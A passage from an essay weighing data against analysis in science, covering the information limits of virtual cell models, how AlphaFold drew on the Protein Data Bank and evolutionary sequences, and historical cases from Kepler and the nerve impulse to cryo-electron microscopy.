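where N is the number of cells, I_∞ is the information a model would get from unlimited cells, and s determines how fast it gets there. N_sat is the number at which the model is one bit short of that limit. For most of the models and tasks it was below 10,000 cells, which Gowri and colleagues take to mean that current datasets are largely big enough. That may be too strong when the whole prize is only a couple of bits. With s at 0.3, for example, a model with ten times N_sat cells would still be half a bit short, and one with a hundred times N_sat would be a quarter of a bit short.

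The experiment also didn't test predictions of how cells respond to perturbations, where the usual goal is to predict an average over many cells. For an average, more cells can make up for fewer RNA copies per cell, since counting a tenth of the RNA in a thousand cells yields about as many copies as counting all of it in a hundred. The law for N also covers only adding more cells from the same embryo or blood sample, not adding a new cell type.

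### A noisy record and the wrong record

Noise in a measurement is a different problem from measuring the wrong thing. Gowri and colleagues derive their formula from a simple model that shows the difference. Let Y be the quantity of interest and let the instrument measure

X = Y + U

where U is variation that has nothing to do with Y. The instrument then adds noise of its own. A more sensitive instrument reduces that noise, but it records U just as faithfully as Y. In this model,

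I_max = ½ log₂ [(variance of Y + variance of U) / variance of U]

so I_max depends on how closely the measured quantity is related to the one that matters. If the variance of Y is 15 times that of U, I_max is 2 bits. If the variances are equal, it is half a bit. The formula for noise then gives:

| Signal-to-noise ratio ÷ reference value | Information if I_max is 2 bits | Information if I_max is 0.5 bits |
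|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 1.54 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 10 | 1.94 bits | 0.47 bits |

Even the noisiest measurements of the closely related quantity provide more information than the cleanest measurements of the loosely related one. If a neutrophil's RNA contains no information about which side of the cell its steering enzyme is on, I_max is zero and the formula gives zero bits at every signal-to-noise ratio.

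In practice, though, a low I_max doesn't prove that an instrument is recording the wrong thing. Geneformer had a lower I_max than scVI on the same data, so it failed to extract some of the information in the RNA.

### Three explanations for the shortfall

When a model predicts responses that are too similar across cell types, the model itself may be bad, it may have been trained on too few cell types to learn what makes their responses differ, or the differences may depend on something that RNA profiles of untreated cells don't reveal. All three problems produce the same error, because a model that can't predict how a new cell type will differ scores best on most measures by predicting something close to the average response.

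Some evidence points to weak models. *The Delta Gap* (2026) predicted the response to a new knockdown from the responses to similar knockdowns in the training data. It scored 0.211 when it used GEARS's predictions to choose the similar knockdowns, and 0.592 when it used the true response, which is unavailable in a real prediction. The training data therefore supported much better predictions than GEARS's choices produced. But the gap overstates how much a better model could gain, since the information needed to choose the right knockdowns may not have been available before the experiment.

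Larger and more elaborate models have mostly not outperformed simpler ones, which suggests that model capacity is not the main problem. *PerturBench* (2024) found that simple designs could outperform more sophisticated ones and kept improving with larger datasets. *OCCAM* (2026) reports strong results from simple neural networks. In the 2026 contest, teams with quite different methods finished almost level behind Illumina. They may all have made the same mistake, but a shortage of useful data is a more natural explanation for the near-tie.

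The case that the data cover too few biological contexts seems stronger. *Position: Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* argues that this is the main reason models fail. A dataset of a hundred million cells from 50 cell lines has only 50 examples of how cell type changes a response. *Causal Cellular Context Transfer Learning (C3TL)* (2026) used three large perturbation datasets, one with 48 cell lines, one with 24 contexts and one with only a handful. *VCBench* (2026) found that models identified affected genes less accurately when the test cells were chosen to be unlike the training cells than when they were chosen at random. Training on more varied contexts should help with that, though the result would look much the same if unusual cells differed in ways that RNA measurements didn't show.

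One complaint from people who blame the readout is that RNA is the wrong thing to predict. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting how fast cells multiply, how strongly they contract or whether T cells become exhausted. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* objects that a cell "is not just a vector of gene expression counts". That may be a good reason to distrust even an accurate model of RNA, but it can't explain why models predict RNA inaccurately.

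Cell models may be inaccurate because their data leaves out quantities that affect how a cell responds. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes RNA as only a fingerprint of an internal state that nobody can observe directly. If two cell lines have similar RNA but package their DNA differently, or have different proteins already active, the same knockdown may affect them differently. Time may matter too, as LaPierre argues. Hu and Chen (2025) note in *Insights into Artificial Intelligence Virtual Cells* that existing tests don't handle dose and timing systematically. If every cell line were sequenced the same number of days after the knockdown, a model could mistake a slow response for a weak one.

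The shortage of contexts is probably the largest of the three problems at the moment, given Illumina's lead and the repeated finding that perturbation data from other cell lines help most. But that evidence doesn't show how accurate the models would become with more contexts. Although Illumina's data cover more than 200 cell lines, its model still predicted more than ten times too many affected genes.

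### An experiment that could separate them

*OCCAM* recommends measuring the same perturbations across many contexts, and with different assays, to separate biological differences from technical ones. Making the same 300 knockdowns in 200 cell lines, with 100 cells per knockdown in each line, would take 6 million cells. Repeating everything on another day, to see how well the two experiments agree, would bring the total to 12 million. Xaira has already sequenced more than twice that many. With 1,000 cells per knockdown, as in Arc's 2025 data, the repeated experiment would take 120 million cells, slightly more than Tahoe's drug dataset contains.

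Researchers could then train models on 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 of the lines, always with the same total number of cells, and test them on the other 40. If accuracy on those 40 kept rising as training lines were added, the models had been trained on too few contexts. If one model did much better than the rest with identical data, the others had been weak. The agreement between repeats would show how much the models could still improve.

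Suppose instead that accuracy levelled off well below that ceiling for every model. The next step would be to measure something else in untreated cells from each line, such as which stretches of DNA are open or which proteins carry phosphate groups, and give the data to the same models. A jump in accuracy would suggest that RNA was the wrong readout, or at least an incomplete one. As a control, some of the models should get a second, equally expensive batch of RNA data instead, because any extra measurement can help by reducing noise.

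Even if accuracy levelled off as the data grew, a better model might still improve it. A more direct test is to look for pairs of cell lines, or the same line grown under two conditions, whose untreated RNA profiles match as closely as two repeats of the same measurement but whose responses to the same knockdown consistently differ. A model that receives only the RNA profile and the name of the gene has to make nearly the same prediction for both. If there were many such pairs, more RNA data from untreated cells would not fix the problem. Finding almost none would make information missing from the RNA profile a poor explanation for the models' errors.

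## What AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank show

People on every side of the dispute cite AlphaFold. Those who want more data credit the Protein Data Bank, the archive it was trained on. Those with more faith in intelligence reply that the archive was public for decades before anybody used it so well, and those who want new instruments note that every structure in it came from an expensive machine. All of this is true, so the case is a useful precedent only if one can separate the data's contribution from the method's.

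### Fifty years of measured shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and most proteins fold into one particular shape. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, with some exceptions. Shapes are harder to measure than sequences, which can be read cheaply. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers crystallise many copies of a protein, fire X-rays at the crystal, and use the way the rays scatter to calculate where the atoms are. Many proteins won't crystallise. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared a Nobel Prize for it, estimates in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that one structure typically takes a year and $100,000.

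The Protein Data Bank (PDB) began in 1971 as the first open-access data resource in biology, according to *Protein Data Bank PDB fifty three years young*. RCSB PDB (2026) reports that the archive held a quarter of a million structures in April 2026, of which about 81 percent came from X-rays, 13 percent from electron microscopes and 6 percent from nuclear magnetic resonance. But electron microscopes produced more than half of the structures that researchers deposited in the first three months of 2026.

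The Protein Data Bank had about 140,000 structures when Jumper's team built AlphaFold 2, according to Jumper. A 2017 analysis from Rutgers University estimated that replacing it would cost $12 billion, and RCSB PDB's *Impact* now puts the cost above $20 billion.

### What related sequences give away

AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species, which contain a lot of information about the protein's shape.

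Suppose the 20th and 90th amino acids in a chain touch when the protein folds, and hold together because one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that flips the charge at position 20 will make them repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless the charge at position 90 flips too. Many such mutations have occurred during evolution, and mostly the combinations that work have survived. Now suppose a biologist lines up 1,000 related sequences and finds that half have a positive charge at position 20 and half have one at position 90. If the two charges were independent, about 250 sequences would have a positive charge at both positions. If only 50 do, the biologist can infer that the positions probably touch, without measuring a structure.

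Correlations can also mislead. If position 20 touches position 90, and position 90 touches position 150, then 20 and 150 will vary together even if they are far apart. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, describe how researchers dealt with this by borrowing a model from statistical physics. It gives each possible sequence s a probability

P(s) ∝ exp[Σ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)]

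where sᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ reflects which amino acids are common there, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly positions i and j directly favour certain combinations. A program adjusts h and J until the model reproduces how often each pair of amino acids occurs in the real sequences, while assuming as little else as possible. In the example, the direct links from 20 to 90 and from 90 to 150 already explain why 20 and 150 vary together, so J for that pair stays near zero. Large values of J suggest contacts, and enough contacts largely determine the shape.

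This approach took off in the early 2010s, when cheap sequencing made huge numbers of related sequences available. AlphaFold's success therefore depended on a new kind of instrument, which measured DNA rather than shape, as well as an old archive. Jumper said in his Nobel lecture, quoted in Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper > CV*, that biologists discover protein sequences about 3,000 times faster than structures.

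### Same data, better methods

Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested protein structure prediction every two years. The organisers find structures that laboratories are about to solve and give entrants only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, which nobody outside the laboratories had seen when the entrants made their predictions.

The main score, GDT_TS, looks at one atom in each amino acid. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as an average over four distances:

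GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of those atoms that the prediction places within one angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) of where they should be, P₂ is the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent of atoms within the four distances scores 77.5. Bouatta and colleagues write that a score of 70 roughly means the overall shape is right, and that scores above 95 are within the accuracy of experiments.

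The hardest targets at CASP are proteins with no detectable relatives of known structure. The best median score on these targets was about 40 at CASP12 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 at CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Over all targets, the median rose from 68.5 for the first AlphaFold to 92.4 for AlphaFold 2.

Other entrants could use the same public structures and sequences. On 87 targets from CASP14, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 on a different similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the next best group averaged 0.74, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*. Jumper says the two versions of AlphaFold trained on exactly the same data. If so, almost all of the improvement between 2018 and 2020 came from the method.

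No single idea explains the roughly 30-point gap between the two versions of AlphaFold. Many people credited a part of the program that handles rotations in space, but Jumper says that removing it lowered the score by only two or two and a half points. The largest drop in the team's tests, perhaps 12 to 15 points, came from removing both that part and the step that feeds a predicted structure back through the program for refinement.

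DeepMind's money may have mattered less than one would think. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it to the same accuracy in about 50,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. At two dollars an hour, that would be $100,000, the cost of measuring one protein structure. But this leaves out the cost of finding the method, and Jumper says even a very successful machine-learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten.

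Ahdritz and colleagues also retrained the program on much less data. They scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the distances between nearby parts of a protein. It peaked at 0.83 with all of the roughly 132,000 structures and passed 0.81 with 10,000. With 1,000 it reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13. Jumper concludes that his team's ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data.

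That is probably too generous. The retrained programs were tested on a sample of newly published structures, while CASP's organisers choose targets that are harder than average. Ahdritz and colleagues also reduced only the number of training structures. Even the program trained on 1,000 of them received the related sequences for each protein, so it still used an enormous amount of sequence data.

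The PDB had roughly 10,000 structures by the end of the 1990s, but they were less varied than a random 10,000 from today's archive, and there were far fewer related sequences to go with them. These differences weaken the argument that the archive was nearly big enough 20 years before AlphaFold 2 and that biologists spent those years waiting for better analysis.

The variety of the training data mattered a great deal. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept only 5 percent of the known fold types, which left about 2,000 protein chains, the score fell to 0.57. Training on 1,000 chains chosen at random gave a higher score with half as many examples. Cell models also seem to benefit more from new cell types than from more cells.

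General-purpose AI also needs the data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested leading coding agents on protein structures. They did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without them. Physics could in principle replace the data, since a good enough simulation of the atoms would show the protein folding, but Bouatta and colleagues report that such simulations had worked only for small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids.

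### Where the examples run out

Naef and Bronstein suspect that AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because the Protein Data Bank already covers most of the shapes that natural proteins take. When researchers applied the model to known sequences on a large scale, it predicted only one new fold. But it does more than retrieve known structures. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a version mostly on proteins made of helices, and it scored about 0.7 on proteins that combine helices with flat sheets, although its training data contained very few sheets.

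The programs do worse where there are fewer examples or the related sequences are less informative. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of CASP16, held in 2024, which included several such problems. For single proteins, though, accuracy had stopped rising because most predictions already matched experiments about as closely as experimental error allows.

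AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over one angstrom for drug-like molecules attached to proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists need an error of about one angstrom or less, so roughly half of the predictions were good enough. But these were well-known drug targets, and the PDB already contained similar examples. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply for complexes unlike those in the training data. Naef and Bronstein report that predictions of how proteins bind to each other also depend on similar examples.

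More data of the same kind could help here. A British project called OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 protein–drug complexes in five years, about twice as many structures as the PDB has collected since 1971. The project is a good test of whether more data helps, because the target is clear and the instruments already exist.

Antibodies are harder for a different reason. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years have correlated mutations in their sequences, but an immune system can produce a new antibody against a virus within weeks. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this missing evolutionary signal is the likely reason that predictions of antibodies attached to their targets are often poor. Even the best group, which combined AlphaFold with physics-based methods, succeeded only partially. More sequence data, though cheap, might not help because it doesn't contain the information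 needed to predict these structures.

RNA has both of these problems, and few RNA structures have been measured. The PDB added just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. At CASP16, deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA shapes, and almost every prediction was poor when no similar structure was known.

Proteins also move, and a crystal mostly captures one position. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2 may be best understood as a predictor of the shape a protein takes under common crystallisation conditions. That shape is often a very good proxy for what the protein does in a cell, but some proteins switch between quite different folds in response to signals.

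Bryant and Noé retrained the program without the alternative shapes to test whether it could work out a second shape by itself. It then predicted 57 percent of the alternative shapes correctly, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. Most of the successes involved small or moderate movements. The program struggled with large movements and consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape it hadn't seen. Earlier work suggested that AlphaFold 2 had memorised such shapes during training, so Schafer and Porter (2025) ran a similar test in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*.

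At CASP16, ten targets had more than one shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those had an accurate prediction of a shape nobody had seen before. Apparent failures are hard to score, because a prediction that matches no known structure might be a real shape that no experiment has captured yet.

Predictions of how strongly a drug binds were worse still. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.42, a measure of how well predictions rank the drugs. If there are no ties, the chance of putting a random pair in the right order is

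(1 + τ) / 2

or 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Errors in the measurements mean that even perfect predictions would reach only about 0.73, or 87 percent, according to Gilson, Eberhardt and Škrinjar. In a second round the organisers gave entrants the true structures, and the predictions didn't improve. Missing structures therefore weren't the main problem. Gilson and colleagues suspect the formulas that turn a structure into a binding strength, which would make this a failure of analysis. It also means that a perfect AlphaFold would still leave chemists without one of the numbers they most want.

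### Where the newest models stand

CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a sign of a plateau, and designed the 2026 contest, CASP17, around problems where deep learning "has yet to deliver". *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that in the CASP17 results, released at the end of November, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody-target complexes. The team's program gathers more evolutionary data, runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best candidate. The article gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

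Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that a program called ESMFold2 has extended the method to more proteins, producing a new open atlas of predicted structures. DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely done what it was built to do and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

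### Is a virtual cell a similar problem?

Several features of protein structure made it unusually suitable for machine learning, and a virtual cell has few of them so far:

| What helped with proteins | The situation for cells |
|---|---|
| A defined target, the positions of a protein's atoms | No agreed definition of a cell's state |
| One archive with a standard format | Many datasets that differ with each laboratory's chemicals and software |
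| Blind tests since 1994 | An annual contest since 2025, the Virtual Cell Challenge, and continuing disputes over scoring |
| A cheap input that contains much of the answer | RNA from untreated cells, which may not show how they will respond |
| Usually one main answer for each sequence | Responses that vary with cell type, dose and time |

The format and the tests are the easiest to fix, because they mostly take money and agreement. A contest can also choose a target, as the Arc Institute did when it asked entrants to predict RNA levels after a gene knockdown. AlphaFold's target was narrow too. "We are not a model of the entire cell," says Jumper, who describes the program as predicting the result of one kind of experiment. But a protein's shape was worth predicting because it explains much of what the protein does. Nobody knows whether RNA levels after a knockdown will be as useful.

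A clear target also lets researchers work backwards from the result they want. The Brotman Baty Institute's *Virtual cells* gives the example of protein design, which starts with a desired shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. The equivalent for a cell would be to look for a drug that produces a healthy state, which requires someone to specify that state first.

The hardest feature to reproduce is the cheap input, the sequences of related proteins. Evolution had in effect already run the perturbation experiments for proteins, because each related sequence records a set of mutations that left a working protein, and reading a sequence costs almost nothing. The RNA of an untreated cell contains no such record of how that cell responds when a gene is knocked down. The nearest equivalent is the effect of the same knockdown in other cell lines. The leading teams in the Virtual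 Cell Challenge relied on these measurements, which are informative, but laboratories have to pay for each one.

Andrew Carroll, who works on AI for genomics, argues that virtual cells will resemble genetic association studies more than AlphaFold. These studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a particular trait or disease. Most variants have tiny effects, which only very large samples can detect. Early studies of a few thousand people found fairly little, and results improved as samples grew into the hundreds of thousands. If virtual cells follow the same pattern, they will improve gradually as laboratories add data, not suddenly through a better algorithm as AlphaFold did in 2020, and many of their predictions will stay only partly right.

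This comparison seems a better guide than AlphaFold to the results so far. Simple methods are hard to beat, and the team with data from the most cell lines won the 2026 contest. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a knockdown is an experiment and gives much better evidence of cause and effect than an association does. The comparison could also fail if someone finds an input as informative about cells as related sequences are about proteins.

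### How much AlphaFold sped things up

AlphaFold can predict in minutes a structure that might have taken a year to measure. But when TIME asked about its effect, Jumper said he was proudest that it was making all of structural biology "five or ten per cent faster". Both figures can be true if measuring the kinds of structures AlphaFold predicts well was a small part of the field's work. If making one step instantaneous speeds up a field by 10 percent, that step took about 9 percent of the field's time (1 − 1/1.1).

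It's a rough estimate from 2024 by somebody with an interest in the answer, and it may leave out studies that nobody would have tried before. One of Jumper's examples involves midnolin, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. Researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with each of almost 500 proteins that it might act on. In about 40 percent of the predictions, midnolin gripped a piece of the other protein like a clamp. The researchers then removed the gripped piece from about ten of the proteins. In nine cases the cell stopped disposing of the protein, and in the tenth it stopped after they also removed a second piece that AlphaFold had identified. Measuring 500 structures would have cost around $50 million at Jumper's price, so the predictions made the study possible, but the researchers still needed living cells to test them.

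## Past discoveries that waited for data, and others that waited for analysis

AlphaFold needed both a large archive and a new method, but in some older discoveries only one of the two was missing. To judge which, we can ask what changed just before the discovery, and whether a far better analyst could have made it from the records that already existed. Any answer is partly a guess, because nobody can rerun history to check.

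### Kepler, the nerve impulse and the genome

In 1600 Johannes Kepler started work on the orbit of Mars. He used the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who had measured the planets' positions for decades with large sighting instruments and no telescope. Tycho's positions were usually accurate to about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), while those of earlier astronomers were often off by ten.

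Kepler began with a model from antiquity in which Mars moved on a circle. The Sun was slightly to one side of the centre, and on the other side was the equant, a point from which Mars would appear to move at a constant rate. When Kepler placed the Sun and the equant at unequal distances from the centre, the model gave Mars's direction from the Sun to within about two arcminutes but got its distance wrong. Placing them at equal distances from the centre made Mars's distance from the Sun more accurate, but its direction was then off by up to eight arcminutes, a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler wrote that he could have ignored this error if Tycho had been a less careful observer. Instead he gave up the circle, and after years of calculation arrived at the ellipse.

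The misfit depends on the eccentricity e, which measures how far the Sun is from the centre of the orbit. Seen from the Sun, the largest difference between the equal-distance model and the true ellipse is roughly

e²/4 radians

For Mars, the orbital eccentricity e is about 0.093, which gives a discrepancy of 7.4 arcminutes. For Jupiter, e is about 0.048, which gives only 2 arcminutes. If Kepler had worked on Jupiter, he could reasonably have blamed the discrepancy on Tycho's instruments.

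A better analyst probably couldn't have found the ellipse in older records. Averaging 16 positions with random errors of ten arcminutes each would have reduced the error to 2.5 arcminutes, small enough to reveal a misfit of 7.4, but astronomers had few old positions of Mars to average. Many errors also came from sources that affected every measurement, such as a badly aligned instrument, and averaging doesn't remove those. The new data weren't enough on their own, since Tycho and his assistant Longomontanus had the same records as Kepler and kept to circles.

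The nerve impulse is a stronger case for instruments. By the 1940s physiologists could record the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane as an impulse passed, and they had an equation for the current:

I = C dV/dt + Σ g(V − E)

I is the current through a patch of membrane, V is the voltage across it, and C is the charge it stores per volt. The sum covers each type of ion, mainly sodium and potassium. Each g is a conductance, which measures how easily that ion crosses, and each E is the voltage at which the ion has no net tendency to cross. Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to know how the conductances changed during an impulse.

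An ordinary recording can't show this, because it gives only the total current at each moment and there are at least two unknowns. Suppose V is 0 millivolts, E is +50 for sodium and −77 for potassium, and the ions carry a net current of 1 milliamp per square centimetre into the cell. Conductances of 30 millisiemens per square centimetre for sodium and 6.5 for potassium would produce that current, but so would 40 and 13.

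The voltage clamp holds V constant, so dV/dt is zero, the first term disappears, and every V − E is fixed. Any change in the current must then come from a change in a conductance. To separate the two ions, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced some of the sodium in the seawater around the nerve. This lowers sodium's E, and if E falls to the clamped voltage, no net sodium crosses. Suppose the current in the example then changes from 1 milliamp inward to 0.5 outward. Potassium must be carrying the 0.5, so its conductance is 0.5/77, or 6.5 millisiemens. In normal seawater, sodium must have carried 1.5 milliamps inward to leave a net 1 inward, so its conductance was 1.5/50, or 30 millisiemens. The calculation assumes that removing sodium doesn't affect the potassium current, and it ignores a small leak of other ions.

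A better analyst could have gone part of the way without the clamp. In 1949 Hodgkin and Bernard Katz diluted the sodium around a nerve and saw the impulse shrink, which suggested that sodium drives its rise. Somebody who guessed the right equations could also have fitted them to ordinary recordings, but it was the clamp that revealed their form. Plesa notes that solving the four equations by hand took weeks. The equations predicted that an impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The result was impressive because nobody had used the speed to fit the equations.

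Analysis could reveal almost nothing about the human genome until somebody had read the DNA. In the early 1970s, Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam spent about two years reading 24 letters of DNA. Nobody could have worked out the human sequence from proteins, because only 1 or 2 percent of the genome codes for them. Even in that part, 61 three-letter codons specify only 20 amino acids, so an enormous number of DNA sequences could code for a typical protein.

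The Human Genome Project needed both better analysis and better data. In 2000, after ten years of work on the data, a graduate student named Jim Kent took about a month to write the program that assembled the project's first draft. But no program could assemble the whole genome from the fragments the project had. Suppose part of the genome runs A-R-B-R-C-R-D, where R is a repeated stretch longer than any fragment the machine can read. A genome that runs A-R-C-R-B-R-D would yield exactly the same fragments, so the order of B and C can't be determined from them. About 8 percent of the genome, much of it repeats, was still missing when the project ended in 2003. Researchers had filled in nearly all of that gap by 2022, using machines that could read much longer fragments.

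### Neptune, crystals and brain maps

The discovery of Neptune needed almost no new data. After William Herschel found Uranus in 1781, astronomers found records of it as a star from as early as 1690. By 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard could not fit one orbit to both the old and the new positions, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. By the mid-1840s Uranus was roughly two arcminutes from where Bouvard's tables put it, an error that Tycho Brahe might have missed with the naked eye but that was obvious with a telescope.

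Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin searched near Le Verrier's predicted position and found Neptune within one degree of it.

People had even recorded Neptune itself. Galileo drew it as a star near Jupiter in 1612. In 1795 astronomers at a French observatory noted its position on two nights, saw that the positions differed, and rejected the first as a mistake. The positions differed because the planet had moved, so a better analyst could have discovered Neptune from those two readings, 51 years early.

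But the planet's mass and distance were difficult to separate, because a planet four times as heavy and twice as far from Uranus would pull on it just as hard when the two were closest. Le Verrier's predicted planet had about twice Neptune's mass, and its average distance from the Sun was 36 times the Earth's, when the right figure was 30. The calculation also couldn't have come much earlier, because Uranus and Neptune were closest around 1821 and the clearest effects of the pull built up over the next two decades.

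Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit rotates slightly faster than the known planets can explain. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the extra rotation with general relativity, again without new data. Analysis solved both problems, but the mismatch alone didn't show whether to expect a new object or a new law. A mismatch between a cell model and data is even harder to interpret, because biologists have no starting point as reliable as Newton's law.

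When X-rays scatter from a crystal, a detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, which describes where its crests fall. Crystallographers need both to calculate the positions of the atoms. Around 1950, Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle developed "direct methods", which recover the phases from the strengths. These methods work because electron density can't be negative and is concentrated in atoms.

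An inequality that David Harker and John Kasper published in 1948 shows how this is possible. If a crystal's structure is symmetrical about a point, each phase is just a plus or a minus sign. Let U₁ be the signed strength of one wave, as a fraction of the largest possible value, and let U₂ be the same for the wave that corresponds to half the spacing. Then

U₁² ≤ (1 + U₂)/2

Suppose the detector measures strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. The left side of the inequality is then 0.64, and the right side is 0.75 if U₂ is positive or 0.25 if it is negative. The left side cannot exceed the right, so U₂ must be positive, although no instrument recorded its sign.

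Most signs don't follow with such certainty. Direct methods therefore look at groups of three related waves, whose phases tend to add up to about zero. For similar atoms, the strength of that tendency is

κ = 2|E₁E₂E₃|/√N

where the Es are the waves' strengths relative to the average for such waves and N is the number of atoms in the crystal's repeating unit. With three strong waves (E = 2 for each) and 64 atoms, κ is 2. The cosine of the summed phases then averages 0.70, where 1 would mean certainty and 0 no information. With 6,400 atoms, κ is 0.2 and the average falls to 0.10. Direct methods transformed the study of small molecules but failed on most proteins. For those, crystallographers had to make extra measurements, for example by soaking heavy atoms into the crystal and seeing how the pattern changed.

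More recently, neuroscientists had images of whole brains that they couldn't yet analyse. An electron microscope can photograph thin slices of brain in enough detail to follow a neuron's branches, but somebody has to trace each branch from one slice to the next. Tracing the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans by hand took more than a decade. In 2018 researchers released images of an entire fruit fly brain in about 7,000 slices, far too much to trace by hand. Software trained to recognise the edges of cells did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The finished map, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons.

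People had been unable to see in the pictures which chemical messenger a synapse releases. Nils Eckstein, Alexander Bates and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from a synapse's appearance which of six messengers it releases, and the network was right for 87 percent of synapses and 94 percent of neurons. Optimists expect AI to find this sort of hidden information in existing records, though the network needed examples that other experiments had already identified. The pictures also don't reliably show the small junctions through which some neurons pass electrical signals directly, and they can't show signals drifting between distant cells, which turned out to matter in the worm.

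### When better detectors needed better software

Around 2013 biologists started to get near-atomic structures of many proteins that they couldn't crystallise. They used cryo-electron microscopy, which freezes copies of a molecule in thin ice and photographs them with a beam of electrons. A strong beam would destroy the molecules, so the pictures are very faint, and software has to combine tens of thousands or more. The beam also makes the molecules move, which blurs the pictures.

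If a molecule's positions during the exposure have a standard deviation of σ, detail of size d keeps only this fraction of its strength:

exp(−2π²σ²/d²)

When σ is one angstrom, detail ten angstroms across keeps 82 percent of its strength, but detail 3.4 angstroms across keeps only 18 percent. Averaging more pictures can make up for this loss, but noise falls only with the square root of the number of pictures, so recovering the finer detail would take about 30 times as many as if σ were zero. When σ is two angstroms, it would take about 860,000 times as many.

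New detectors that recorded electrons directly were fast enough to film the molecules instead of taking one long exposure. Software could then align the frames before adding them together. Old cameras hadn't recorded separate frames to align, and adding the new frames without alignment would have blurred the image again. Other programs handled the problem that each molecule is frozen at an unknown angle. Sjors Scheres's RELION, for example, weighted many possible angles for each picture by probability instead of using a single best guess. In December 2013 Yifan Cheng, David Julius and colleagues reported the structure of TRPV1, a protein that senses heat and chilli peppers, at 3.4 angstroms.

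The old equipment could occasionally do as well. By 2010 another team had reached 3.3 angstroms for a virus using photographic film. The virus's shell repeats the same parts 60 times, so each picture provided as much data as up to 60 pictures of an ordinary protein. Good analysis could therefore make up for poor detectors when a structure contained enough identical parts, but most proteins have little or no symmetry.

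### Counting tools and ideas

These cases are famous partly because they illustrate a point well, so they don't show whether missing data or missing analysis is more common. The physicist Freeman Dyson attempted a broader count. He listed seven major revolutions driven by concepts in the past 500 years, associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud, Einstein and quantum mechanics, and about 20 driven by tools. In a talk quoted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, Dyson complains that Thomas Kuhn, in his famous book on scientific revolutions, based his idea of them on quantum mechanics alone. Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* calls tool-driven revolutions "Galisonian", after the historian Peter Galison.

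Dyson's count depends heavily on how one classifies each revolution. He classes Newton's as conceptual, although it built on Kepler's laws, which depended on Tycho's instruments. He credits the double helix to X-ray diffraction, but that tool was already 41 years old when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure in 1953. They built models to fit measurements others had made, including Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, so the discovery could equally be called a success of analysis.

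In *Physicists and astronomy* (1981), the astronomer Martin Harwit listed 43 kinds of cosmic phenomena, from stars and planets to quasars and gamma-ray bursts, and looked up when astronomers discovered each one and how old the necessary technology was. The large majority of the discoveries between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of astronomers first using a powerful new technique, and none relied on an instrument more than 25 years old. Theorists had rarely predicted what the observers found.

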